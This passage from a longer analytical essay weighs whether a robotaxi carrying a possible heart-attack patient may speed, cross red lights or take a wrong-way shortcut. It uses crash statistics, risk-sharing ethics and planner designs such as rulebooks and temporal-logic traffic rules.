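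The difference was much smaller on the way to the patient, 4.6 against 5.4. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that two crew members usually share the work in front on the way out, while on the way back the driver is alone there, perhaps driving faster and distracted by what is happening in the back. If that is right, part of the added danger comes from overloading a human driver and would not apply to software.

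The study also misses some harm because it counts only crashes that delayed the ambulance, has no data on injuries, and leaves out crashes among other vehicles after an ambulance disrupts traffic. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) cites a rough estimate that these "wake effect" crashes are five times as common as those involving the ambulance itself. If they are included, lights and sirens would add about 60 crashes per 100,000 trips. If one in 100 of those crashes were fatal, which is probably too high, lights and sirens would add 0.6 deaths per 100,000 trips, about 60 times the power model's estimate for modest speeding.

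Many in the ambulance profession have concluded that crews use lights and sirens too often. EMS1, a trade site that cites a joint position by 14 associations, wants managers to review every transport that used them. It considers the risk justified only if hospital staff performed a life-saving procedure as soon as the patient arrived. That test is stricter than the calculation supports for a confirmed heart attack, where arriving two minutes sooner saves about 28 lives per 100,000. The test makes more sense for the typical patient, who gains nothing from those two minutes.

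### The comparison

On this arithmetic, a violation does more good than harm when

probability that the emergency is real × survival gained > added risk of death per person × number of people exposed

Crash statistics usually give the added risk as a single number, deaths per trip. Weighing that number against the benefit to the passenger treats the benefit as interchangeable with a danger to a pedestrian, a moral assumption that many people would dispute.

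There is no good figure for how much risk crossing on a red light adds. *Magnitude of, trends in, and associated factors of road traffic collision* found that crashes in central Ethiopia had about five times the odds of being fatal if a driver had failed to give way. But *The Dilemma of Road Safety in the Eastern Province of Saudi Arabia* found that crashes involving a red-light violation were less likely to be fatal, a result it calls counter-intuitive and attributes to cameras at junctions. Both studies concern how deadly a crash is once it happens, not how often a car that stops, checks and then crosses would hit someone.

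That number has to come from assumptions. Suppose somebody is approaching during one crossing in 20, the car fails to notice one such person in 1,000, and one in 20 of the resulting collisions is fatal. Multiplying these rates gives one death per 400,000 crossings, or 0.25 per 100,000.

Estimates for the wrong-way shortcut involve more guesswork. Suppose the car could save two minutes by driving 300 m against the traffic on a one-way street, which takes 36 seconds at 30 km/h. Suppose also that half the time it meets oncoming traffic and has to back out, saving no time. If one meeting in 200 ends in a collision and one collision in 20 is fatal, the shortcut adds 12.5 deaths per 100,000 attempts. The nearest real evidence concerns overtaking, which also puts a car in the path of oncoming traffic. *Estimation of the population attributable fraction of road-related injuries*, which used police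 records from rural Iran, found that overtaking multiplied the odds that a crash was fatal by 5.5, compared with 3.3 for speeding.

The table uses the heart attack figures, with gains and deaths per 100,000 trips.

| Violation | Lives saved if every emergency is real | Deaths added | Probability of a real emergency needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h instead of 50, power model | 28 | 0.01 | 0.04% |
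| 60 km/h instead of 50, ambulance crash rates | 28 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Empty red light, after stopping to check | 14 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Wrong-way shortcut | 14 | 12.5 | 89% |

Most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack. Suppose one in 20 passengers who report it is having one. Speeding would then save 1.4 lives per 100,000 trips and cause between 0.01 and 0.6 deaths, a net gain on either estimate. Crossing the empty junction would save 0.7 lives and cause 0.25 deaths, a smaller net gain. The wrong-way shortcut would cause about 18 deaths for every life it saved.

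Even if speeding doubled the risk of a fatal crash on a 10 km drive, that risk would still be tiny, while an untreated heart attack is very dangerous. Expected deaths alone therefore can't justify a strict ban on speeding in such cases.

### What would reverse the result

The weakest assumption is that arriving two minutes earlier means treatment two minutes earlier. In the stroke study by Wham and colleagues, which covered 3,161 patients, ambulances with lights and sirens took 8.9 minutes to reach hospital and the others took 11.6. Once at the hospital, the first group did not receive clot-dissolving drugs or thrombectomy significantly faster, and after adjustment its patients left hospital in no better condition. The 2.7 minutes may still have helped, because the study measures treatment times from the hospital door, which leaves out the faster drive, and its sample was probably too small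 to detect the benefit of a few minutes. But if a heart team needs another 20 minutes to get ready, a patient who arrives two minutes early waits two minutes longer. With one real emergency in 20, crossing on red is worthwhile only if it brings treatment forward by at least about 20 seconds.

The red-light result also depends on how empty the junction is. If someone is always approaching, the added deaths rise from 0.25 to 5 per 100,000, far more than the 0.7 lives saved. Even at a quiet junction, crossing on red causes more deaths than it prevents if the car fails to detect one person in 300 instead of one in 1,000, which could easily happen on a wet night with a parked lorry blocking the view. The benefit of the minutes saved is uncertain too. At the bottom of the confidence interval for heart attacks, crossing on red causes more deaths than it prevents, and speeding has a net benefit only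 on the power model's estimate.

For a sicker patient, even the wrong-way shortcut can save more lives than it loses. If the passenger is certainly in shock from a heart attack, and two minutes saved would prevent 600 deaths per 100,000, the shortcut would save 300 lives and lose 12.5. But the car would need information about his condition, and a patient that ill needs an ambulance crew more than a fast taxi ride.

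Human crash records may not apply to automated driving. They include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi's starting risk may be lower. But millions of kilometres driven within the speed limit provide little evidence of how a system performs above it. Its sensors' range may be too short for the higher speed, and its predictions of what other road users will do are based on how they react to law-abiding cars.

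The reactions of other road users are the hardest part of the risk to model. A driver waiting to turn across the road sees a car 83 m away and assumes, from habit, that it is doing 50 km/h and will arrive in six seconds. At 60 km/h it arrives in five. Drivers who hear an ambulance's siren at least know that their usual assumptions no longer hold, yet ambulances still crash more often when they use the siren. A speeding robotaxi looks like any other car, so other drivers get no such warning.

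The calculations also leave out serious injuries. If there are ten serious injuries for each road death, and each injury counts as a fifth of a death, the harm from speeding more than doubles. By the power model's estimate, the benefit of speeding is still much larger than the harm.

### Saving time lawfully

Even where speeding passes the test, it saves few lives. If an operator carried 1,000 heart attack patients a year and sped with all of them, it would save about one life every three and a half years, and lawful measures could save more.

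Calling the hospital ahead can save time without endangering anyone. Wham and colleagues found that advance notice was associated with a 31% shorter wait for a brain scan among stroke patients. For someone who would otherwise wait 20 minutes, that is about six minutes, three times what speeding saves. Crews may have been more likely to call ahead about the clearest cases, which would exaggerate the effect. Delays in emergency care are also much larger than the two minutes saved by speeding. In Britain, the share of heart attack patients whose artery doctors reopened within 120 minutes fell from 50% to 34% over a decade, and *Rising system delays in STEMI reperfusion* identifies delays before hospital as the main cause.

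Route choice can also save time. Cutting 1.7 km from the trip saves as much time as driving at 60 km/h. A robotaxi that normally avoids a faster road for comfort or cost could use it in an emergency, if the road is within its operating area. It should also stop at the emergency entrance, because dropping a man with chest pain at the hospital's main door, or at a legal parking spot across the street, could lose all the time saved on the way.

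Signal priority is the best substitute for crossing on red. Some cities already have equipment that turns lights green for approaching ambulances. If a city extended this priority to a robotaxi with a confirmed emergency, the car would save the same minute at each junction as it would by crossing on red, while cross traffic stopped at a red light as usual. Priority at three lights could save three minutes, more than speeding does. Other drivers would wait briefly, and the city would have to make sure that only genuine requests were granted.

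A police escort adds the siren that the robotaxi lacks, but an officer has to reach the car first. If the two meet halfway through a 12-minute drive, going at 60 km/h for the rest saves one minute, and stopping to wait for the officer would probably take longer than that. An escort also brings some of the crash risk that ambulances have. An escort makes more sense on a long rural drive, where the officer has time to catch up and enough of the drive remains to save time.

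## Whose risk counts, and how much

The estimates for speeding and crossing on red added up deaths regardless of who would die. When the robotaxi hurries, the man in the standard case gets all the benefit, while cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers face much of the added danger. They could reasonably object that a manoeuvre does not become fair to them just because it saves slightly more people than it kills.

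### Four rules for sharing risk

A vehicle can apply a rule for sharing risk only if its software can calculate it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turns several such rules into formulas. For each possible manoeuvre *u*, the software estimates the risk *R*ᵢ(*u*) to each person *i* nearby by multiplying the probability of a collision by the severity of the injury. The rules differ in how they compare these risks.

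The simplest rule is to choose the manoeuvre with the least total expected harm:

minimise *R*₁(*u*) + *R*₂(*u*) + … + *R*ₙ(*u*)

The best argument for minimizing total expected harm is that an operator sets one policy for millions of trips, so chance variations average out and the policy with the lowest expected total will almost certainly hurt the fewest people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Making them compulsory will save about 100 people a year, though no one can know in advance who they will be.

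Hansson also describes a case where he thinks a rational person could reject the option with the fewest expected deaths. Gas is leaking in a factory. A repairman can fix the leak, with a 0.9 chance of dying, or the factory can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks it may be unfair to him. About nine more expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness. His argument is easier to accept in a case from his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk where the totals are closer, and the choice is between a 0.9 risk for one person and a 0.01 risk for each of 100 people.

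Another rule protects whoever is worst off:

minimise the largest *R*ᵢ(*u*)

The maximin principle draws on John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. The argument is that people live separate lives, so a small gain for many does not make up for a grave danger to one, and the person in most danger has the strongest complaint. Geisslinger and colleagues use a stricter version that compares the severity of possible injuries and ignores their probability, so a remote chance of killing someone counts for more than a near-certain broken leg.

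A planner can also try to make risks equal, by minimising the average gap between any two people:

minimise the sum of |*R*ᵢ(*u*) − *R*ⱼ(*u*)| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs

The case for this rule is that a low total risk can hide a steady transfer of risk from some road users to others. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Nobody agreed to that transfer, and people with low incomes may be more likely to drive small cars.

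Finally, a ceiling rules out any manoeuvre that puts too much risk on one person:

exclude *u* if any *R*ᵢ(*u*) is greater than *R*max

The vehicle then uses another rule to choose among the remaining manoeuvres. A risk ceiling protects each individual from being sacrificed for a better total, and it fits ordinary judgement. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, most people think it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion.

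It is hard to decide where in that huge range to put the ceiling. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that traditional theories of rights contain no threshold, since under them even the theft of a penny is a violation. The number must therefore come from somewhere else, which is less of a problem in practice than in theory because authorities already set such limits. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that when authorities set an urban speed limit, they implicitly weigh acceptable risk against traffic flow.

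### One overtaking manoeuvre, judged four ways

Suppose the robotaxi comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. It can stay behind her or overtake by crossing into the other lane, where a driver is approaching. Overtaking would get the man to hospital a minute sooner. For simplicity, assume he is certainly having a heart attack, with a 5.8% risk of death, and that the minute would save 14 lives per 100,000 such patients, as estimated earlier. The crash risks are invented.

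| Risk of death per 100,000 manoeuvres | Stay behind | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, from illness or a crash | 5,800 | 5,787 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 13 |
| Approaching driver | 1 | 4 |

The passenger gains 13 rather than 14 because overtaking also slightly increases his risk of a crash. Suppose also that the ceiling is 5 per 100,000 and applies only to the risk the car imposes on people outside it.

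| Rule | Stay behind | Overtake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total | 5,802 | 5,804 | Stay behind |
| Protect the worst off (highest risk) | 5,800 | 5,787 | Overtake |
| Equal risk (average gap) | 3,866 | 3,855 | Overtake |
| Ceiling of 5 (highest risk to an outsider) | 1 | 13 | Stay behind |

The least-total rule and the ceiling give the same answer here only by chance. If the cyclist's risk from overtaking were 10 instead of 13, overtaking would have the lower total, but the ceiling would still forbid it. If the car instead spread the 15 extra deaths over 30 pedestrians, at 0.5 each, the ceiling would allow the manoeuvre, but the least-total rule would still reject it.

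Protecting the worst off gives an extreme result because the man is in so much more danger than anyone else. The car could raise the cyclist's risk of death to nearly 1 in 17 to reduce the man's by 13 in 100,000, and he would still be the worst off. One reply is to count only the risk from crashes, which would make the cyclist the worst off and keep the car behind her. But that ignores the man's illness, which is the reason to hurry. A better reply is to compare what each person stands to lose. Waiting would add 13 in 100,000 to the man's risk, while overtaking would add 12 in 100,000 to the cyclist's, so he has a slightly stronger complaint.

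A worse problem with the equal-risk rule is that it can favour an action that puts everyone in more danger. Suppose the next light is red, so overtaking saves no time. Overtaking would put the passenger, the cyclist and the driver in more danger than waiting, yet the average gap would fall from 3,866 to 3,865 because the cyclist's risk would move closer to the sick man's. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Defenders of equality usually answer that equality should be one consideration among several. That is sensible, but the car's decision would then depend mostly on another rule.

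Limiting the risk to each person and then minimising total harm avoids the worst of these results. The car would first rule out any manoeuvre that adds too much risk for any one person outside it, then choose the remaining option with the lowest expected harm, including harm from the passenger's illness. It would stay behind the cyclist, but it could still speed modestly on a clear road. This is because even the higher of the earlier estimates, 0.6 deaths per 100,000 trips, covers everyone the car passes, so each person's share is tiny.

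However, limiting the risk of each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total risk a person accumulates. A cyclist who commutes along a road to a hospital might meet hurrying cars every week, so an operator would also have to track how often it sends such cars down the same streets.

### Rescue against endangerment

Most people believe they have a duty to help someone in mortal danger if they can do so without too great a sacrifice. They also believe they have a duty not to endanger others, which they usually consider stronger. In a standard philosophical example, rescuers driving to save five people from drowning find someone trapped on the only road. Few people think the rescuers may drive over the trapped person, even though doing so would kill one person and save five.

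Causing such a death with good intentions is still killing, not merely failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if you hit someone with your car while trying to avoid killing a larger number of people, you have still killed her. By that standard, the people who programmed the robotaxi to hurry share responsibility for killing a cyclist it hits on the way to hospital, whereas if the man dies because it kept to the speed limit, the cause of his death is a blocked artery.

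James Rachels challenged this distinction in 1975 with a pair of cases, which a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If he is right, the robotaxi's programmers should count the passenger's death and the cyclist's equally.

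The usual reply is that both men are so wicked that the difference between their acts is hard to see. That difference may still matter in other cases, and it seems to matter on the road, where the cyclist was in no special danger until the car created it.

Even so, the example of the trapped man proves less than it seems to, because the rescuers know they will kill him, while the robotaxi would only add a small chance of killing someone. Hansson notes that a duty never to add any risk would ban driving altogether. The duty not to endanger people therefore has to depend on how large the risk is. At 13 in 100,000, the cyclist has a serious objection. A pedestrian whose risk rises by one in 100 million has a very weak objection, which a good chance of saving a life could outweigh.

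The duty to rescue also depends on what else the operator could do. If calling an ambulance, alerting the hospital in advance or getting priority at traffic lights would help the man as much, the operator can meet its duty to him without endangering anyone else.

### Consent and mutual benefit

Nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risk from a car hurrying past them. Hansson argues that requiring everyone's actual consent would bring society to a standstill, because any resident could veto everyone else's driving. Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. But people weigh risks differently, and Hansson doubts that anyone has shown they would agree on one rule.

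Going out on the street is not consent either. A woman who must cross a road to get to work has little choice, and at most she accepts the risk from traffic that follows the rules.

Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because that would let people exploit the person at risk. Requiring each risk to bring her a greater benefit is too strict, because she gains nothing when a stranger drives across town. But people can exchange risks. She accepts the danger from the stranger's driving, and he accepts the danger from hers. They can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when two people each live near a factory whose products the other uses.

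Mutual advantage alone would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside that society. Hansson therefore also requires fairness. A person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

A policy of hurrying in emergencies could meet this test, since anyone might become a passenger with chest pain. By the earlier estimates, speeding for passengers who report chest pain saves 1.4 lives per 100,000 trips and causes at most 0.6 deaths. If everyone used robotaxis equally, the policy would be more than twice as likely to save any given person as to kill them.

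Some people use robotaxis more than others, however. Someone who cannot afford them, or lives outside the area they serve, would bear the risk without the benefit. The risk would also be concentrated near hospitals, where many people on foot are old, ill or visiting someone who is. An operator could reduce the unfairness by giving emergency rides to people without accounts and by keeping strictly to the speed limit on streets near hospitals.

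There are two reasons to demand this of robotaxis but not of ambulances, which put the same people at risk. Ambulances serve people whether or not they are customers, and they warn other road users with sirens.

The word "equitable" is a vaguer part of Hansson's test. In his encyclopedia entry, he suggests that a fair system might have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. That would support some priority for a sick passenger, but it would equally support extra protection from fast cars for a blind pedestrian. Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal that needs more detail. The rule's main practical effect is that an operator must be able to tell a particular pedestrian why it is fair to expose her to the risk, as well as show that speeding is worthwhile on balance.

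### What a car owes its passenger

A doctor owes her own patients more than she owes strangers, and a passenger may have a similar claim on the car that carries him. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that passengers probably expect some partiality, partly because they see the car as acting on their behalf. The researchers treat being the passenger as one relevant fact to weigh alongside everyone's welfare. A robotaxi passenger's claim has a further basis, because he cannot drive the car and may be unable to get out safely, so he depends on its operator in a way that a pedestrian does not.

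But a doctor's special duty has limits. She may cancel other appointments to treat a patient in danger, but she may not knock over a stranger in the corridor to reach him sooner. By the same reasoning, the robotaxi operator should have staff help the sick man, divert the car and give up fares for him. Its duty to him is a much weaker reason for putting pedestrians at greater risk, since they have no contract with the company.

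A common objection is that people forgive a father who speeds to hospital with a sick child. They mostly excuse him because he is frightened and acting once. An operator decides calmly, in advance and for every car in its fleet, so it needs a reason that justifies the policy, not just an excuse.

The potential victims also differ in whether they can be identified. Staff can hear the man struggling to breathe, but nobody can say in advance which pedestrian a policy of speeding would kill. Societies often spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths through safety measures. Hansson finds this preference hard to defend because the suffering seems to be the same either way, though he allows that people may have stronger duties to those they can identify.

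Goodall suggests accounting for it differently, by giving a person's life more weight as their death becomes more likely. A man with a 5.8% risk of dying would then count for more than a cyclist with a 0.013% risk. This reflects how people respond to emergencies, but if the extra weight is large enough, the approach has the same fault as protecting the worst off, because a small gain for the man could justify a large danger to the cyclist.

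### Building the rules into software

In 2016 Goodall set out a general method in which the car multiplies the severity of each bad event by its probability, adds up the results for each manoeuvre and compares the totals. His example, from a Google patent, is a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. The car can move left to see better, but this carries some risk of a crash. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, which gives a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1.

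The crash penalties total 6.5, while the penalty for interfering with a planned right turn is 50, so the car would avoid the move mainly because it might miss its turn. Goodall notes that these magnitudes are only examples, but the choice of numbers can determine the outcome. His method was a proposal and has no test results, and people would have to set every magnitude. One advantage is that an investigator could see after a crash which numbers led to the decision, which is harder with a system that has learned from data.

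#### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues take a different approach, called Ethical Valence Theory. Each road user has a claim on the car, and the claim is stronger the worse a collision would injure them. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find protecting that kind of person. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against people outside.

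They worked through a crash in which the car must hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence, here the pedestrian, unless that would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless that would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
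|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed every collision is severe, so the "altruistic" car runs over the pedestrian and the "egoistic" one hits the wall. In the most dangerous crashes, anyone who chose a profile by its name would get the opposite of what they expected.

Under the theory, people choose the profile and the features that determine valence. The example includes age among those features, although Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibits distinctions based on age and other personal features. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and say such limits might leave only broad categories, such as cyclist and pedestrian.

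#### Planning for everyone's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built an early planner that handles ordinary driving as well as crashes. It generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each road user on each path, and rules out paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. It then picks the remaining path with the lowest combined penalty for risk, travel time and discomfort. The risk penalty is a weighted sum of total risk, inequality in risk between road users, and the worst possible injury. Risks count for less when they fall on the people responsible for creating them.

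They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk at all. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the ethical planner left the car with about the same risk as the selfish one did and reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. There were few crashes, so this does not show that the planner fails, but its benefit to pedestrians and cyclists is clearer in predicted risk than in harm in the simulated crashes.

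The researchers gave all the rules equal weight in their tests, and say that social consensus should determine the weights and the ceiling. They did not test the discount for responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car. If the robotaxi carrying the man in the standard case sped, another car using this planner could treat the robotaxi as responsible for the danger and give the man's safety less weight, although he was ill and not driving. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise a similar problem with a pedestrian who runs into the road, since he may be careless or fleeing for his life.

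Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that, in the debate after the planner's publication, critics objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The overtaking example supports the second objection, since minimising total risk and equalising risk lead to different manoeuvres. A weighted sum of the rules produces an answer, but it does not justify the weights.

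Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A cyclist who can't see the car, or can't tell what it will do next, is at more risk than the car's sensors would indicate. In 683 simulated scenarios, they tested a planner that gave equal weight to both points of view. Compared with a planner that considered only the car's perspective, this one accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that considered only other people's perspectives had the highest overall risk, because it put so much risk on the car.

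These results came from simulations in which other road users did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those people were about the car. The idea still applies to the sick passenger, because a speeding robotaxi is harder for other drivers to predict.

#### Learning from experience

Software can learn to drive by trial and error rather than by calculating the best path from fixed formulas. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used this method, called reinforcement learning, to train a system named EthicAR. The training rewarded progress and smooth driving and aimed to keep an ethical cost below a limit. That cost combined total risk, inequality and the worst possible injury, using formulas from Geisslinger and colleagues. Li and Okhrin trained the system in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

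With the strictest limit, EthicAR's average risk to others was 0.071 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard system with no penalty for risk. EthicAR also had a lower risk to itself than the selfish version, 0.029 against 0.041. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving protects the car too, which is plausible because a car that keeps its distance from others is harder to hit. With the loosest limit, however, the selfish version was safer for itself, at 0.025 against 0.031. The scores also varied so much between scenarios that the gap between EthicAR and the selfish version is uncertain, though the improvement over the standard system is much larger.

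In one test, a cyclist was riding on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard system tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind. People still have to choose the rewards, the weights and the cost limit. The limit applies to the average cost over many situations, so an individual could still face a high risk.

The planners by Evans, Geisslinger, Tolksdorf, Li and their colleagues count only injuries from collisions, so the passenger's illness would not affect their calculations. His need for speed could count only as a preference for a shorter trip, which is worth very little. Goodall cites US government figures that value an hour of travel time at $13.30 and preventing a death at $9.4 million. A minute is then worth 22 cents, the same as a 1 in 42 million chance of saving a life. For a confirmed heart attack, a minute is worth about 6,000 times more. Engineers could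 add that medical benefit to the calculation, but they would need to limit the risk to others first, or a large enough benefit could justify almost any manoeuvre.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Public opinion is one possible source for the weights. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys in the United States in 2015 about cars that could sacrifice their passengers to save pedestrians (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2016). In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

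When survey participants imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In another survey, participants rated their likelihood of buying a car at 59 if the government did not regulate such choices, but at 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want others to have cars that minimise deaths but want a protective one for themselves. They warn that requiring cars to minimise deaths could delay the adoption of safer vehicles and cause more deaths than it prevented.

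There are several reasons not to rely on these numbers. The participants were paid online volunteers in one country, and the researchers themselves say that public opinion at that stage could easily change. In the Moral Machine experiment, a later survey that Li and Okhrin cite, preferences also varied widely between cultures. The scenarios given to the volunteers made every death certain, as in the trolley problem, whereas real cars mostly shift small risks, for instance by leaving a cyclist more room. In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, protecting others raised the car's own risk by less than a tenth, which buyers might accept or never notice.

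The surveys asked about sacrificing a healthy passenger, not about endangering others to help a sick one. The same conflict could easily arise in a medical emergency, since people might want their own car to hurry when they are ill but everyone else's to keep to the limit. But robotaxi riders do not buy the car or choose its settings, so the operator could apply one policy to everyone.

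## How software decides which rule gives way

An operator that wants every car in its fleet to treat emergencies alike has to turn its policy into something software can apply at a particular junction. Engineers can fix the priorities in advance by writing each traffic rule as a formula and ranking the formulas, or they can let a language model reason about each case as it comes up. Fixed priorities are easier to check before the car goes on the road, but somebody has to foresee the situations it will meet. A language model can respond to a situation nobody foresaw, but it is much harder to predict what it will do.

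### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Traffic codes are written for people who already know what it means to cross a line or overtake, but software needs definitions it can test against sensor readings. Researchers often write these definitions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"), and some versions add time limits, such as "within 3 seconds".

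Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, write Germany's red-light rule in this notation. Slightly simplified, it is

G((at junction ∧ light is red) ⇒ (before stop line ∧ stopped))

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". At every moment, a car at a junction with a red light must be standing behind the stop line. Each term must correspond to something the car can measure. "Stopped" comes from the speedometer, but no sensor detects "overtaking", so engineers have to define it by the positions, directions and speeds of two vehicles.

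This formula is either true or false, which is too crude for a planner choosing between two imperfect plans. Driving at 51 km/h and driving at 90 km/h both break a 50 km/h limit. A version called signal temporal logic therefore gives each plan a number, its robustness, for how comfortably it satisfies a rule or how badly it breaks it. For the speed limit:

robustness = the smallest value of (50 − speed) at any moment in the plan

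violation = 0 if the robustness is zero or more; otherwise the robustness without its minus sign

A plan that peaks at 60 km/h has a robustness of −10 and a violation of 10.

This measure considers only the worst moment, so two seconds at 60 km/h and ten minutes at 60 km/h both score 10. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) fix this by combining the size of a breach with a weighted term for how long it lasts. They avoid averaging across different requirements because an average can hide a serious breach. In their example, one requirement has a robustness of −100 and another just passes at 0.1. Averaging them gives about −50, half the size of the actual breach.

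### Ranking the rules

Once every rule has a violation score, the planner needs a way to rank the rules by importance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed the rulebook for this purpose in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, an Aptiv company. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, each with a measure of how badly a possible outcome breaks it.

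Engineers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other if they have no good reason to put one first, but the software may then find two plans, neither better than the other, and need another way to choose. The ranking can also include rules beyond traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that Censi and colleagues put ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and local customs, such as taking turns to merge, below it. An ethical rule that outranks a traffic law in effect creates an exception to it.

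Halder and colleagues use a complete ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two plans on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. With exact measurements, however, plans almost never tie. A plan with violations of 3.005 on a higher rule and 100 on a lower one would beat a plan with violations of 3.006 and 2. The researchers therefore sort violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h can fall in the same band, while 10 km/h falls in a worse one.

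Bands also let the software turn a ranking into a single number. In the researchers' example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and has three ranked rules: avoid collisions, make progress, and stay in lane.

| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
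| Stay in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 times the collision band, plus 4 times the progress band, plus the lane band. The progress band never exceeds 6 and the lane band never exceeds 3, so the two lower rules add at most 27 to the score and cannot outweigh a collision. The car passes the vehicle and returns to its lane.

Halder and colleagues tested the method with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The method took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time, took 4.9 seconds and found no plan in 51.3% of scenarios. When both methods found a plan, the plans were almost equally good. In one scenario, the car left its lane to let an ambulance through, returned, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

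The new method is still slow for real traffic, since the car follows each plan for only 0.2 seconds before it needs another. The simulation also predicted that other road users would keep a constant speed. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a road.

Their planner first looks for a plan that breaks no rule, and considers breaking one only if it cannot find such a plan. Waiting at a red light breaks no traffic rule, so the car in the standard case would never consider crossing unless its list also included a rule about getting a sick passenger to hospital. The 12 rules in the test include keeping to a schedule, but it ranks last, below comfort.

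### Weighting the rules

Most planners use a cost function instead, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds up the results. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, come close to a ranking by using very unequal weights. Their controller, developed at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, sorts rules into four tiers:

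| Tier | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, edge of the road | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limits, red lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Hard braking, jerky driving | 100 |
| Efficiency | Distance to other vehicles | 1 |

The controller squares each violation before applying the weight, so it penalizes large breaches far more than small ones. For red lights, the violation is the car's speed near the stop line, minus a small allowance. The penalty at the moment of crossing is therefore more than 200 times as large at 50 km/h as at 5 km/h, which suits a policy of creeping across in an emergency.

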